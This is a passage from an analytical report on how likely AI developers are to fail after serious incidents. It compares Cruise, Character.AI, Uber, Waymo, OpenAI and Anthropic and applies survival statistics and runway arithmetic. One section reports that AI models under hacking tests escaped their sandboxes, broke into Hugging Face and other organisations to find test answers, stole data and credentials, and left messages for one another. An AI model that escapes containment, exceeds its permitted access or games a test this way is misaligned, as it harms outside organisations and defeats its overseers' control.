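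Cruise's accounts are better evidence, and they support much of GM's explanation. The Robot Report noted that GM lost $732 million on Cruise in the third quarter of 2023, which ended two days before the collision. That is a rate of about $2.9 billion a year. The losses were also growing. Figures in Autoblog (2024) imply a loss of about $1.9 billion in 2022, which rose to $2.7 billion in 2023, when Cruise's sales were only $102 million. Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo AI in 2022 for similar financial reasons, with no accident to explain the closure.

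But before the crash, GM was prepared to pay for those losses. Barra had recently said that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and GM had been planning for $1 billion in 2025. GM cut Cruise's spending only after the crash. *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business* (Mathews, 2024) noted that GM had said it was committed to a relaunch up until the December announcement.

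The competition that GM cited was partly a result of the crash. Waymo kept expanding while Cruise took its cars off the road and then rebuilt its testing programme. A few weeks before GM's decision, Waymo opened its service to any rider across 80 square miles of Los Angeles. Without the crash, Cruise would still have faced Waymo, but it would have had another year of paying passengers and driving experience. It would also still have had its permits when outside investors assessed it.

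GM would probably not have closed Cruise in December 2024 without the collision and the way Cruise reported it. But Cruise would still have had a high risk of closing within five years, because it needed about $2 billion a year from GM, which could earn a quicker return on driver assistance.

### Character.AI

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people create and talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or companions. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023.

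In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October, as Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?* recounts. The suit alleged that Character.AI did not alert his parents or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. Families in several other states brought similar suits. The count of months starts in October 2024, when the lawsuit made the alleged harm public.

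By then the founders had left. Google hired them back in August 2024, along with many of their researchers, and paid to license Character.AI's technology. OODA Loop's *Struggling AI Startups Look for a Bailout from Big Tech* (2024) put the fee at $2 billion, and later reports put it at $2.7 billion. The deal was partly meant to buy out early investors. The two companies had considered a full acquisition but thought regulators would probably block it, so Character.AI stayed independent.

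The legal pressure continued for two years. A judge refused to dismiss Garcia's suit. In 2025 the company barred users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. It settled five cases in early 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026), but Kentucky sued in January and Pennsylvania in May. Pennsylvania's case concerned a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. ETV Bharat's *Character.AI में आखिर क्या गलत हुआ?* (2026) reported from court papers that the five settlements were not yet final or paid when Character.AI went bankrupt.

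Meanwhile, the company was trying to cut its losses. It stopped developing its own large models and adapted cheaper ones that other companies had released publicly. It reduced its staff, introduced advertising in mid-2025 and began charging for extra features in early 2026. Its computing bill fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025, according to Spider's Web's *Serwery pożarły ich żywcem. Upadek, który obnaża brutalną prawdę o biznesie AI* (2026), and averaged about $7 million in the first eight months of 2026. It was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

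Character.AI approached 28 possible funders. Only one made an offer, and it proved unworkable, according to Finance.ua's *Первый громкий крах ИИ-стартапа. Почему Character. ai продают*. Then the chief executive, Karandeep Anand, left to become Disney's chief technology officer. Disney also offered jobs to 66 of the company's employees, at a total of $60 million a year, according to Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained*.

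Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 on October 12, 2026, listing assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each. Mint reported that the company hoped to use the process to settle all the legal claims against it together. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. Character.AI warned that it would shut the service down if no acceptable bid arrived for the rest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*.

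On December 2 Character.AI announced that a new company, Smirks and Pangs, had won the auction for its app and business. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reported that other items bring the total offer to just over $32 million, and that a venture fund called Octave backs the buyer. This sale and Disney's licence would together raise about $52 million, roughly a twentieth of the company's value in 2023.

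The bankruptcy court in Delaware still has to approve the sale and will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8. Character.AI expects to complete the sale around December 31, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). A coalition of states objects to the transfer of private chats. It also points out that Smirks and Pangs was formed only a day before it was selected as the opening bidder, and that its owners are undisclosed. Character.AI has promised not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18. The court's decision matters a great deal to users, but Character.AI is unlikely to survive as an independent company either way, because it says the alternative to a sale is winding the service down.

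### How much the lawsuits contributed

Character.AI has explained its bankruptcy in two ways. In a public statement quoted by CBS News, its new chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," which suggests that the lawsuits played a large part. In a court declaration, he wrote that the technology was expensive to run and that the company had struggled to make a profit since it began, which would mean its financial trouble started before the lawsuits.

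The figures for 2026 support the second explanation. From January to August, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month combined. Its best monthly revenue was $5.3 million, in August. If August's costs were close to the average, the company was about $4 million short that month before paying for anything else. Legal fees could account for some of the remaining $4 million to $5 million of the monthly loss, but the company would still have been losing money quickly without them.

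The lawsuits do not seem to have driven away large numbers of customers. Monthly revenue was highest 22 months after Garcia sued, although advertising and the new paid features account for some of that. The age restriction probably did limited financial damage too. Court papers list 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered as under 18, though some children will have given a false age. In August 2026 the average user brought in about 44 cents and cost about 58 cents in computing, so losing an average user would have slightly reduced the monthly loss.

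Character.AI also had problems unrelated to safety. Its founders and many of its researchers left two months before the first lawsuit. In September 2025, Disney demanded that the company stop using its characters without permission, and Character.AI removed them. Character.AI had also stopped building its own models, which weakened the case for investing in it. Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that early backers had valued the company for its ability to improve its own models with data from its users.

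Two similar American developers, Inflection and Adept, ran into trouble without a comparable incident. Both made deals like Character.AI's in 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's employees and licensed its technology, and Amazon did the same with Adept. OODA Loop described all three deals as rescues of struggling start-ups. Character.AI's baseline risk of failure was therefore high even before Garcia's suit.

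The lawsuits probably did most of their damage by making it harder to raise money. An investor in 2026 would have had to accept both the monthly losses and an unknown bill for damages. Of the 28 possible funders, 27 made no offer, though the losses alone might have put most of them off. The lawsuits would also have made buying the whole company less attractive, and Google and Disney could each get the people and technology they wanted without doing so.

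Character.AI would probably have failed or sold itself within a few years even if nobody had sued. Finances contributed more to its failure than to Cruise's, and the incident contributed less. The lawsuits may still have determined whether it had time to find a better buyer.

### Uber's self-driving unit

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The safety driver in the car was not watching the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the driver's inattention and also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures.

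Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and Uber stopped its tests elsewhere. It settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks and later closed its Arizona operation. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company.

The unit recovered better than Cruise did. It returned to public roads in Pittsburgh in December 2018. In April 2019, 13 months after the death, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in it, at a valuation of $7.25 billion. In December 2020, however, Uber transferred the unit to the self-driving developer Aurora in exchange for shares, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

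It is debatable whether that was a failure. Uber received a large stake in a promising company, and the unit's engineers continued their work there. But the unit depended on Uber's money, and Uber invested $400 million in the buyer mainly to end a larger expense. The unit probably could not have continued alone, so the deal counts as a distressed takeover under the definition used here.

The death is unlikely to have been the main reason Uber gave up the unit. Investors who knew about it had put $1 billion into the unit, and in 2020 the pandemic cut Uber's income from rides and pushed the company to drop expensive long-term projects. But because of the accident, the unit lost nine months of road testing and much of its lead, which may have made it easier to give up.

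### OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and software. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident." The models had inferred that the answers to their test were on Hugging Face, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself.

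The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 it announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations, none of which had noticed (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). In one case a model took several hundred rows of a company's data, and in another, login credentials were stolen from a security firm. The models had internet access when they should have had none, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests.

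OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts were both incomplete. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes a fourth Anthropic incident, from January 2026, which the first review had missed. Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had used ten more websites to leave messages for one another, though this was closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI maintained that it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

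Nobody was killed or injured in these incidents, and the damage was limited. They count as serious only because a similar intrusion into a hospital or a power company could have done grave harm. Anthropic described its own incidents as serious. The two companies are a poor comparison for Cruise or Character.AI, because a developer that survives limited damage to a few organisations might not survive an incident in which people die.

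There is little sign so far that the incidents hurt Anthropic's business. Its revenue for July to September 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Quarter-over-quarter growth slowed from about 144 percent to about 47 percent. Some customers may have held back because of the incidents, but fast growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and total revenue isn't enough to separate the two effects. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive computing contracts. It paused its model testing for a time and resumed under stricter security rules.

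Regulators have been slower to respond than California was with Cruise. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month. In the United States, neither the government's two-week suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model nor the state suits against OpenAI were a response to the intrusions. The suspension came in June, before the disclosures, and the suits concern harm to ChatGPT users.

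### Waymo

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so this was a near miss. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, as Fortune reported.

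Waymo lost much less of its business to the ban than Cruise lost to its 2023 suspension. Once Cruise lost its permits, it could not carry passengers in California without a human driver. A week after the ban, Waymo's cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo can continue to earn money and improve its cars while it works to satisfy the regulator.

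In addition to the freeway ban, Waymo had issued two safety recalls by the end of November, and one of them had no remedy yet, according to the motoring site Carscoops. If Waymo cannot fix the problem behind that recall, it could face wider restrictions. An injury during the investigation would make its situation much more like Cruise's.

### What separates the failures from the survivors

The clearest difference is how much each business depended on outside funding. Cruise and Character.AI both spent far more than they earned and needed someone else to cover the gap. GM could afford to keep funding Cruise but decided that its money would earn more elsewhere. Character.AI had no parent company to support it, and Google already had its founders and technology. Anthropic also made an operating loss in the quarter when it disclosed its incidents, but that loss was about 3 percent of its revenue,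 while Cruise's loss in 2023 was about 26 times its revenue.

The regulators' responses differed almost as much. California, Cruise's home state, stopped all of the company's driverless business there but only part of Waymo's. Nobody has stopped OpenAI or Anthropic from selling their models because of the intrusions. But a developer can fail without having its main product halted. Character.AI was able to run its service both before and after it filed for bankruptcy.

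The harm was also worse in the cases that ended in failure. A woman was seriously injured in the Cruise collision, families blamed Character.AI for the deaths of their children, and Uber's car killed someone. The incidents at the surviving companies involved no reported injuries. These cases therefore cannot show how a profitable developer would fare after a fatal incident, or whether Cruise would have survived a near miss. Uber's fundraising in 2019 does show that investors will sometimes support a developer after a death.

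Openness towards regulators may have helped too. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own incidents, while Cruise left out the most important fact about its incident, which gave California another legal ground for suspending it. But the effect of openness is hard to judge because the companies that disclosed more had also done less harm and had stronger businesses.

The survivors' cases are very recent, and Cruise and Character.AI also survived their first few months. On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were just over four months past their disclosures, and Waymo was less than a month past its ban. Four months after the collision, Cruise was still in business and GM was promising a relaunch. Four months after Garcia's suit, Character.AI was operating normally, and it did not file for bankruptcy for another 20 months.

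The table counts from the month in which each incident became public.

| Developer and date | Harm | Regulator's response | Financial position | Backer | Outcome | Months from incident to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving unit, March 2018 | Pedestrian killed | Arizona suspended testing | Dependent on outside money; raised $1 billion in 2019 | Uber, later also Toyota, Denso and SoftBank | Transferred to Aurora; disputed failure | 33 |
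| Cruise, October 2023 | Pedestrian seriously injured | California suspended driverless permits; federal fines of $2 million | Lost $2.7 billion in 2023 on sales of $102 million | General Motors | Owner ended funding | 14 |
| Character.AI, October 2024 | Alleged role in suicides and self-harm by minors | State lawsuits and investigations | Losing $8–9 million a month in 2026 | No owner; Google bought only a licence | Chapter 11; sale awaiting court approval | 24 to filing, 26 to auction |
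| OpenAI, July 2026 | Intrusion into Hugging Face | EU investigation planned | Loss-making, with large outside investment | Microsoft, SoftBank and others | Still operating | 4 so far |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Intrusions into outside organisations | EU investigation planned | Quarterly revenue of $17 billion; operating loss of $567 million | Amazon, Google and others | Still operating | 4 so far |
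| Waymo, November 2026 | Near miss; no reported injuries | California barred it from freeways | More than half a million rides a week; profitable parent | Alphabet | Still operating on city streets | Less than 1 so far |

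## What past survival rates can and cannot support

None of the 51 convicted public companies that Markoff traced failed because of its conviction, while two or three of the six AI developers with a serious incident have failed or are about to. A forecaster can't simply use either group's failure rate as the probability that the next developer to have an incident will fail. Both groups are small enough that chance alone could have produced quite different counts, and the next developer may not resemble the companies in either group.

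### No failures in N cases

A clean record does not mean that the risk is zero. If each company independently has a chance p of failing, the chance that all N of them survive is (1 − p)^N. The higher p is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any p so high that N survivals would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The highest p that remains solves

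(1 − p)^N = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/N

This "rule of three" gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new operation (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). They limit it to groups of more than 30 because the approximation is inaccurate for small ones.

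| Cases without a failure | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150% | 78% |
| 6 | 50% | 39% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 51 | 5.9% | 5.7% |

For Markoff's 51 companies, the bound is about 6 percent. His data are consistent with convictions never destroying a public company, or with about one conviction in 17 doing so. The bound covers only failures that Markoff would have attributed to the conviction.

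An upper bound is a poor best estimate, and using one out of caution can backfire. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give an example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A newborn girl tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 other babies had correctly tested negative. Her chance of having the disorder came out at 5.3 percent with their best estimate of the test's false-positive rate, but only 1.8 percent with the rule of three's upper bound, so the cautious choice made the disorder look less likely. A forecaster who deliberately sets a developer's baseline risk high makes the same mistake, because subtracting a larger baseline from the total risk makes the incident look less dangerous.

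Adding upper bounds for separate causes of failure also gives too pessimistic a total, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose 50 developers have had incidents and none has failed, whether from lack of cash, a halt order or the loss of customers. A forecaster who calculates a 6 percent bound for each cause and adds them gets 18 percent, although the same 50 survivals put the bound on failure from all causes together at 6 percent.

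### Some failures in n cases

When some companies have failed, a simple method is to start with a rough prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the cases. Statisticians often describe the prior with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It has roughly the same effect as having already seen a failures among a + b companies. A common choice when little is known is Beta(0.5, 0.5), the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a failure and half a survival to the data. After k failures in n cases, the average of the updated distribution is

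estimated failure rate = (k + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The middle 95 percent of the same distribution gives an interval for the true rate. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend this interval or the similar Wilson interval for small samples. For two failures in six cases, the usual textbook formula gives an interval from −4 to 71 percent, even though a failure rate can't be negative.

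The calculation below counts Character.AI as a failure, although the court has not yet approved its sale. It covers all six AI developers in the earlier table, with and without counting the disputed failure of Uber's self-driving unit, and then Markoff's companies, counting failures from any cause.

| Group | Failures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers, Uber's unit counted as a survivor | 2 of 6 | 36% | 8% to 71% |
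| AI developers, Uber's unit counted as a failure | 3 of 6 | 50% | 17% to 83% |
| Convicted public companies | 4 of 51 | 9% | 3% to 18% |

Reclassifying one company moves the AI estimate by 14 percentage points. The intervals are so wide that, based on the AI record, failure could be either unusual or the normal outcome. The intervals also account only for chance, and they assume that the cases are independent and similar to the one being forecast.

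The prior strongly affects the estimate when the group is this small. A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every failure rate as equally likely and seems as neutral as the Jeffreys prior. For Markoff's data, which show no failures caused by conviction, the uniform prior gives an estimate of 2 percent and the Jeffreys prior 1 percent, a difference that would change few decisions. For OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers with no failures, the estimates are 25 percent and 17 percent. Winkler and colleagues recommend using existing knowledge to set the prior in such cases, since both of these priors assume an even chance that the failure rate is above one half.

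### Three reference classes, three answers

Putting all six AI developers in one group was a choice. A robotaxi unit and a chatbot company have different costs, customers and regulators, so a forecaster might prefer to use only the cases most like the new one. But any developer resembles several groups, and those groups can have different failure rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

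The table of AI developers contains only one company that mainly sells chatbots to consumers, Character.AI. One failure in one case gives an estimate of 75 percent. At least three other developers belong in that class:

- Chai, which runs a similar app. In March 2023 a Belgian widow said that her husband had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with one of its chatbots.
- Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika. British prosecutors said in 2023 that a Replika chatbot had encouraged a man who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow in 2021.
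- OpenAI, which the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide.

All three are still operating. Adding them cuts the estimate from 75 to 30 percent.

| Reference class | Developers | Failures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving units | Uber's unit, Cruise, Waymo | 2 of 3 | 63% | 18% to 96% |
| Consumer chatbot companies | Character.AI, Chai, Luka, OpenAI | 1 of 4 | 30% | 3% to 72% |
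| Developers of the most advanced models | OpenAI, Anthropic | 0 of 2 | 17% | 0% to 67% |

The highest estimate is nearly four times the lowest. OpenAI appears in two of the classes, so its estimated risk is 30 percent if the forecaster classifies it as a chatbot company and 17 percent if they classify it as a developer of advanced models.

People could also disagree about which companies belong in each class and what counts as a failure. If Uber's sale of its unit was not a failure, the self-driving estimate falls to 38 percent. Tesla, which named its Full Self-Driving feature in a 2022 securities filing after a fatal crash, could be a fourth member of the self-driving class. Adding Tesla as a survivor, while still counting Uber's unit as a failure, gives 50 percent. But Tesla is not much like Cruise, because it is a profitable carmaker and its cars' owners must supervise the system.

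The three intervals overlap almost completely, so the data can't show that self-driving units are more likely to fail than chatbot companies. A forecaster who believes this needs other evidence, such as how much more money a robotaxi service spends before it earns anything.

Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, so a forecaster cannot avoid it by treating the probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency. A forecaster should calculate the rate for several reasonable classes and report the spread.

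### Why a past rate may not carry over

Even a large, well-chosen group of past cases can mislead if the new case differs from them. Most past incidents were milder than the ones people now worry about. Waymo's near miss, for instance, is a poor guide to what would happen to a developer whose AI system shut down a power grid. No AI developer has yet faced damages clearly larger than everything it owns, so the rule of three gives no bound on the failure rate for that degree of harm.

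The best survival figures also come from listed companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases for companies registered with the SEC, as companies listed in the United States must be. Only 2,230, about a quarter, involved one. Most AI incidents therefore happen outside the group that Markoff and the share-price researchers studied. Basker and Miranda's study of hotels and shops after Hurricane Katrina suggests that figures from listed companies overstate survival for small, young firms, which were much more likely to close.

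#### Cases that make the news

Incident databases depend on press coverage, as Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge, so they miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Companies had themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of the 1,901 incidents for which the researchers could compare filings from before and after the incident. When a company goes bankrupt, reporters write about its earlier accidents, but a developer that quietly fixes a problem and carries on may never appear in a database.

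Suppose 100 developers have a serious incident and ten of them fail. If the press covers nine of the ten failures but only 30 of the 90 survivors, the record contains nine failures in 39 cases, or 23 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. The record can also understate failure, because a little-known start-up may have an accident and close without anyone connecting the two. The first count of chatbot companies left out Chai and Luka because survival had made them less prominent, which suggests that the record overstates failure for AI developers.

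Some incidents are missing from the data because even the developer did not know about them. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that some of Anthropic's intrusions went unnoticed from April 2026 until the July review. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told them that nobody knows how common such hacking is. ITPro reported that the review missed the January intrusion because it relied on an AI search of the transcripts. Developers that never looked for incidents would appear in the data as companies without one, which also distorts any comparison group used for the baseline.

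#### Cases that are too recent

The first calculation counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo as survivors of their 2026 incidents, although less than five months have passed since each one. Statisticians call such cases "censored" because observation stops before the outcome is known. Treating them as survivors makes the failure rate look too low. Leaving out all censored cases would waste information and could make the rate look too high, because recent companies that failed quickly would still be counted while those that have survived so far would not.

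The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use in trials, avoids both errors by counting each company only for as long as someone has observed it. At each failure, it calculates the share of companies still under observation that survived, then multiplies those shares together. Six AI cases have at least a year of observation: Uber's unit, Cruise, Character.AI, Chai, Luka and OpenAI's 2025 lawsuit.

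| Months after the incident | Companies under observation | Failure | Share surviving that failure | Running survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | Cruise | 5/6 | 83% |
| 26 | 4 | Character.AI | 3/4 | 63% |
| 33 | 3 | Uber's unit | 2/3 | 42% |

OpenAI drops out after the first row because its lawsuit is only 15 months old. The estimated chance of failure is zero within 12 months, 17 percent within 24 months and 58 percent within 36 months. The 36-month figure falls to 38 percent if Uber's sale does not count as a failure. The incidents of July and November 2026 don't affect these figures, because less time has passed since them than the shortest time any company in the record took to fail. With so few companies, each percentage has a very wide margin of error, but the delay is informative because a forecaster who looked only at the first year would have seen no failures.

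#### Cases that are linked

All the formulas above assume that each developer's survival is independent of the others'. The 2026 cases violate that assumption. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's. In the Los Angeles Times' *Another bot from a top AI company escapes and hacks multiple firms* (2026), Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, blamed the weak test environments on competitive pressure that affects every leading developer. The companies also share many of the same investors. If those investors lost confidence in AI, several developers could fail in the same year, whereas easy funding could keep all of them in business.

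Three developers surviving the same good year for investors is weaker evidence than three surviving in different decades. The correction for linked share returns in event studies gives a rough idea of how much weaker. Nobody knows the true correlation between the outcomes of the three 2026 cases, but if it were 0.5, the variance factor would be 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the three survivals would carry about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. Two failures among six developers would then become two among 4.5, and the estimated failure rate would rise from 36 to 45 percent.

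#### Damage to buildings and damage to trust

There is no simple way to turn a closure rate from Hurricane Katrina into one for AI developers, because some differences between the two cases favor developers and others hurt them. Katrina wrecked buildings. A safety incident leaves a developer's software and offices intact, which should make recovery cheaper. But a developer has to win back trust while its competitors are still open, whereas the storm closed nearby competitors too. Governments also lend money to hurricane victims but are more likely to fine or suspend a company at fault.

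### Whether a poor base rate is worth using

With so many sources of error, some risk consultants would discard the base rate entirely. Risky Thinking's *What percentage of businesses fail following a disaster?* argues that the percentage would not matter even if someone could calculate it. The September 11 attacks disrupted or destroyed about 18,000 small businesses, from hot dog stalls to financial firms, and an average across all of them would be of no use to a candle manufacturer. The consultant advises owners to examine their own business instead.

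An average failure rate should not be the final estimate for one company, because developers' risks can differ widely. Suppose half of all developers have a 5 percent chance of failing after an incident and the other half, with little cash, have a 60 percent chance. The average is 32.5 percent, which is wrong for every developer. An insurer that covers a hundred developers, half from each group, can still use the average to predict its total number of claims.

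But examining one company closely can also bias a forecast. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who forecast from the details of their own case tend to be too optimistic, and that comparing it with past cases helps correct this bias. After a frightening accident, an outside observer may make the opposite error and assume the company is finished. Close examination also still depends on past cases. A forecaster who calls six months of cash dangerously little is relying on what happened to other companies with that much cash.

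A rough base rate is most useful for catching extreme forecasts. None of the six AI developers with a long enough record failed within a year of an incident, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate for six cases is 39 percent. An analyst who gives a developer a 90 percent chance of failing within a year therefore needs a specific reason, such as an order that shuts down the developer's only product. The base rate is too rough to distinguish a 10 percent chance from a 25 percent chance. A forecaster has to look at the company's cash, legal position and customers to choose between those.

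### Conclusions the figures license

- A conviction alone seldom destroys a listed company of the kind that prosecutors have been willing to convict. The rate is probably below 6 percent.
- AI developers that fail after a serious incident tend to do so in the second or third year, so a forecast for the first year should usually be much lower than one for three years.
- A forecast that failure within three years is almost impossible, or almost certain, needs strong evidence about the particular company.

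### Conclusions they do not license

- That AI developers have a known failure rate after an incident. The estimates here run from 17 to 63 percent depending on the reference class.
- That OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo have survived their 2026 incidents.
- That incidents caused the failures. All the AI figures give the total risk, not the excess risk.
- Anything about harm larger than the developer's assets.

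## Capital: how large a loss a developer can absorb

After a serious incident, a developer must pay for damages, fines and repairs, and it loses customers whose payments had been covering its costs. How long it can bear both depends on its cash, whether it can raise more, and, to a small extent, its insurance.

### Runway after an incident

A company's runway is the number of months it can pay its bills from the cash it has, at its current rate of loss. After an incident,

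runway = (C − L) / (b + rR)

where C is the company's cash, L is the immediate liability, b is the monthly loss before the incident, R is monthly revenue and r is the share of revenue lost. The formula assumes that costs stay fixed, so each dollar of lost revenue adds a dollar to the monthly loss.

Before an incident, a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in cash, monthly revenue of $5 billion and a monthly loss of $0.5 billion has a runway of 40 months. If the incident eliminates 40 percent of its revenue, the monthly loss rises to $2.5 billion and the runway drops to 8 months. An additional $10 billion liability reduces the runway to 4 months.

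| Share of revenue lost | Runway with no liability | Runway with a $10 billion liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 months | 20 months |
| 10% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 40% | 8 months | 4 months |

For this developer, losing 40 percent of its revenue is worse than owing $10 billion. The opposite can be true of a young company with very little revenue. In 2023, losing every customer would have added less than 4 percent to Cruise's loss.

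The formula is a rough guide because companies can cut costs and delay payments. If the developer in the example cut its costs by $1 billion a month after losing 40 percent of its revenue, it would last 13 months instead of 8. Delaying the $10 billion payment until month 6 would help less, because the developer would have only $5 billion left by then and would fail in month 6 instead of month 4.

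### The judgment-proof problem

A company that could not pay the damages a court might award is called judgment-proof, and it has a weaker incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets runs a 1 percent risk of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, but the developer's expected loss is $10 million, since it can lose no more than it has. On financial grounds alone, it would spend up to $10 million to remove the risk, although spending up to $200 million would be worthwhile for society.

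The size of the liability therefore stops affecting a survival forecast once it exceeds what the developer can pay. A company with $1 billion cannot pay $5 billion or $50 billion. The larger sum mainly reduces the share of their losses that victims recover.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which AI developers could meet a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that sum because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. A disaster could also plausibly cost that much. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost about $10 billion worldwide, and the 2024 CrowdStrike computer outage cost some tens of billions, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

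Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and would benefit if developers bought more insurance. He finished the research before he joined, and the company did not fund it.

His answers, based on figures from about mid-2025, differed by type of developer:

- Large technology groups: Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought it extremely unlikely that $20 billion would exceed what any of them could pay.
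- Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere: A bill of this size would plausibly bankrupt them. Their main assets were software, brands and skilled staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. Staff can also leave easily, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.
- Anthropic: With annualised revenue of about $2 billion, it resembled the other start-ups, but Trout thought it the most likely of them to raise the money if the incident did not frighten its investors.
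- OpenAI: It probably lacked the cash too. Investors had valued it at $300 billion and might pay, or they might rush to sell their shares and push it into bankruptcy.
- xAI: Elon Musk's AI company had little revenue, but Trout considered it much safer because Musk was worth about $374 billion and xAI controlled a large supercomputer.

The reasoning about xAI is the weakest. Shareholders do not normally owe a company's debts, so Musk's fortune would help only if he chose to contribute it. xAI has since merged into Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June 2026. That makes $20 billion easier to pay, though a court might still let victims collect only from the assets of the unit that harmed them.

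Trout doubts that the judgment-proof problem explains much of how developers behave. He expects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. But his test is still useful for estimating whether a developer would survive an incident, and its results for Anthropic and OpenAI have changed.

### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic published detailed accounts in 2026 because it was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on the stock market. At the end of September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It could have paid Trout's $20 billion more than six times over. Business Today's *Anthropic shares plunge after record IPO* put the total raised in November at $119.5 billion, including a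 private sale of shares. About $117 billion of that went to the company, before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold their own shares.

Anthropic's business was also close to breaking even. It made an operating loss of $567 million on $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. The loss included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, even though it had bought $5 billion of expensive short-term computing capacity.

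The net loss for the quarter was far larger, at $23.3 billion. A forecaster should leave most of it out of b, because that part used no cash. The net loss for the first nine months of the year came mainly from changes in the estimated value of convertible notes (debt that can turn into shares) and related liabilities, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

Anthropic's future bills are the greater danger. It had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly seven times its September cash, almost all of it on computing. The largest commitments are about $161 billion for equipment leases linked to the chipmaker Broadcom, $121 billion for Google, up to $120.5 billion for SpaceX and $110 billion for Amazon. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $70 billion is due within 12 months, more than $450 billion in total by 2030, and another $450 billion by 2045.

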